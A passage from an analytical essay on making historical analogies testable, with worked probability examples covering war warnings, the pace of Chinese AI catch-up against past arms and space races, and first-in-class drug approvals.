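| Analyst's estimate (*p*) | Odds in the sceptic's favour after one peaceful decade | After four |
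|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.5 to 1 | about 8,000 to 1 |

The last column assumes that both repeat their estimates every ten years. Someone who had put the chance of war at 50 percent in each decade since 1979 would now have a poor record, while someone who had said 10 percent would have a very good one. Schmidt and Abe gave no numbers, so it is impossible to know which they resembled. Westad's "more likely than not" is strong enough to test, but it has no date. It also depends on present trends, so a defender could explain any period of peace by pointing to a trend that had changed.

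A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people heed the warning. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how Europe stumbled into war in 1914. His brother Robert later wrote that the president did not want anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. If the memory of 1914 helped stop Kennedy from bombing Cuba, the analogy was valuable because the war it warned of did not happen. However, Robert Kennedy was an admiring witness, and the Soviet missiles gave the president another obvious reason for caution.

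Anyone who says a warning prevented a war should be able to point to someone who acted on the warning. In June 2018, Japan and China opened a system for their armed forces to contact each other and avoid clashes at sea and in the air, the kind of precaution someone worried about 1914 might recommend. The two governments had begun discussing it in 2008, so Abe's 2014 remark comparing their relations to those of Britain and Germany before the First World War cannot have given them the idea.

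Hindsight makes old warnings look less reasonable than they were. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, the students tended to overestimate the chances they had given to events that did happen. People generally could not tell how much knowing the result had changed their judgement. A fair assessment of Schmidt's warning would therefore start with what people knew in 1980, when nobody could be sure that the Cold War would end peacefully.

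### Making an analogy testable

Comparing an analogy with a rival can show whether it predicts anything distinctive. In a lecture summarized by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), Ayşe Zarakol of Cambridge compared the present with the seventeenth century, when financial crises, rebellions and a colder climate disrupted much of Europe and Asia. She thinks comparisons with the twentieth century encourage people to expect a short period of disorder and then a clear new order. By the seventeenth-century comparison, disorder could last for decades.

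These expectations differ, but neither comes with a date. Zarakol prefers the term "insights" and does not claim to predict the future. Using history this way is reasonable for planning, as long as nobody later presents the insights as forecasts.

A historical analogy is testable only if it implies a probability for an outcome that anyone can check by a fixed date. Its reference class must be chosen by a rule before the result is known. The test also needs a rival analogy that implies a different probability. Otherwise, an event that supporters of both analogies expected might look like evidence for only one of them.

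### A test for AI

Someone who thinks AI resembles past arms and space races could use those races to estimate the chance that, by 31 December 2028, a Chinese model will match the best score any American model had reached on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2026. The reference class could be well-known firsts that the leader's main rival also tried to achieve.

| First achievement | Leader | Main rival | Time the rival took to follow |
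|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union | United States | 10 months |
| Intercontinental missile test | Soviet Union | United States | 15 months |
| Dreadnought launched | Britain | Germany | 25 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States | Soviet Union | 37 months |
| Atomic bomb test | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
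| Person on the Moon | United States | Soviet Union | Never |

The rival followed within two years in three of the seven cases, so this analogy implies about a 43 percent chance that a rival will follow that quickly. A comparison with earlier AI models suggests a chance of perhaps 95 percent, because the Chinese lag has not exceeded fourteen months since 2023, according to Epoch's figures.

If a Chinese model matches the score in time, the result favours the comparison with earlier AI models by 95 to 43, or about 2.2 to 1. If none does, the result favours the comparison with arms and space races much more strongly, by 57 to 5, or about 11 to 1.

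As with the Thucydides Trap count, the result depends on which cases are included. Adding stealth aircraft, another case of a long lead, would lower the first estimate to three in eight. Analysts should therefore publish their lists of cases before the outcome is known. The test also covers only how fast a rival catches up, not whether a lead in AI brings lasting power or makes war more likely.

### A test for biotechnology

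The US biotechnology commission warned that America would never catch up if China made the key breakthrough first. A prediction about medicines can test this warning. The prediction is that if a Chinese company becomes the first in the world to win approval for a drug that works in a new way between 2027 and 2030, a company from another country will win approval for a drug of the same type within five years. If no Chinese company does this by the end of 2030, the prediction lapses.

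Earlier new types of drug provide one reference class. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette found in 2004 that the first drug of a new type typically had the market to itself for about ten years in the 1970s but for little more than one year by the late 1990s. That record suggests a probability well above half, and 80 percent would be reasonable. Many of the competing drugs were already in development when the first one reached the market, so the estimate depends on companies outside China continuing to work on the same problems as Chinese ones.

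The German dye industry, which kept its lead for decades, is a rival analogy. Someone who expects Chinese biotechnology to follow that path might put the chance of a timely competitor at 30 percent. If one arrived in time, the evidence would favour the comparison with earlier drugs by about 2.7 to 1; if none did, it would favour the dye comparison by 3.5 to 1.

Medicines suit this kind of test because regulators publish their approvals. A forecast about secret biological weapons could take much longer to settle, as the Soviet programme showed. One drug would be weak evidence about a whole industry, so analysts could make the same forecast for every new type of drug that China introduces first. After about ten such drugs, they could check whether competitors had appeared for about eight of them or about three.
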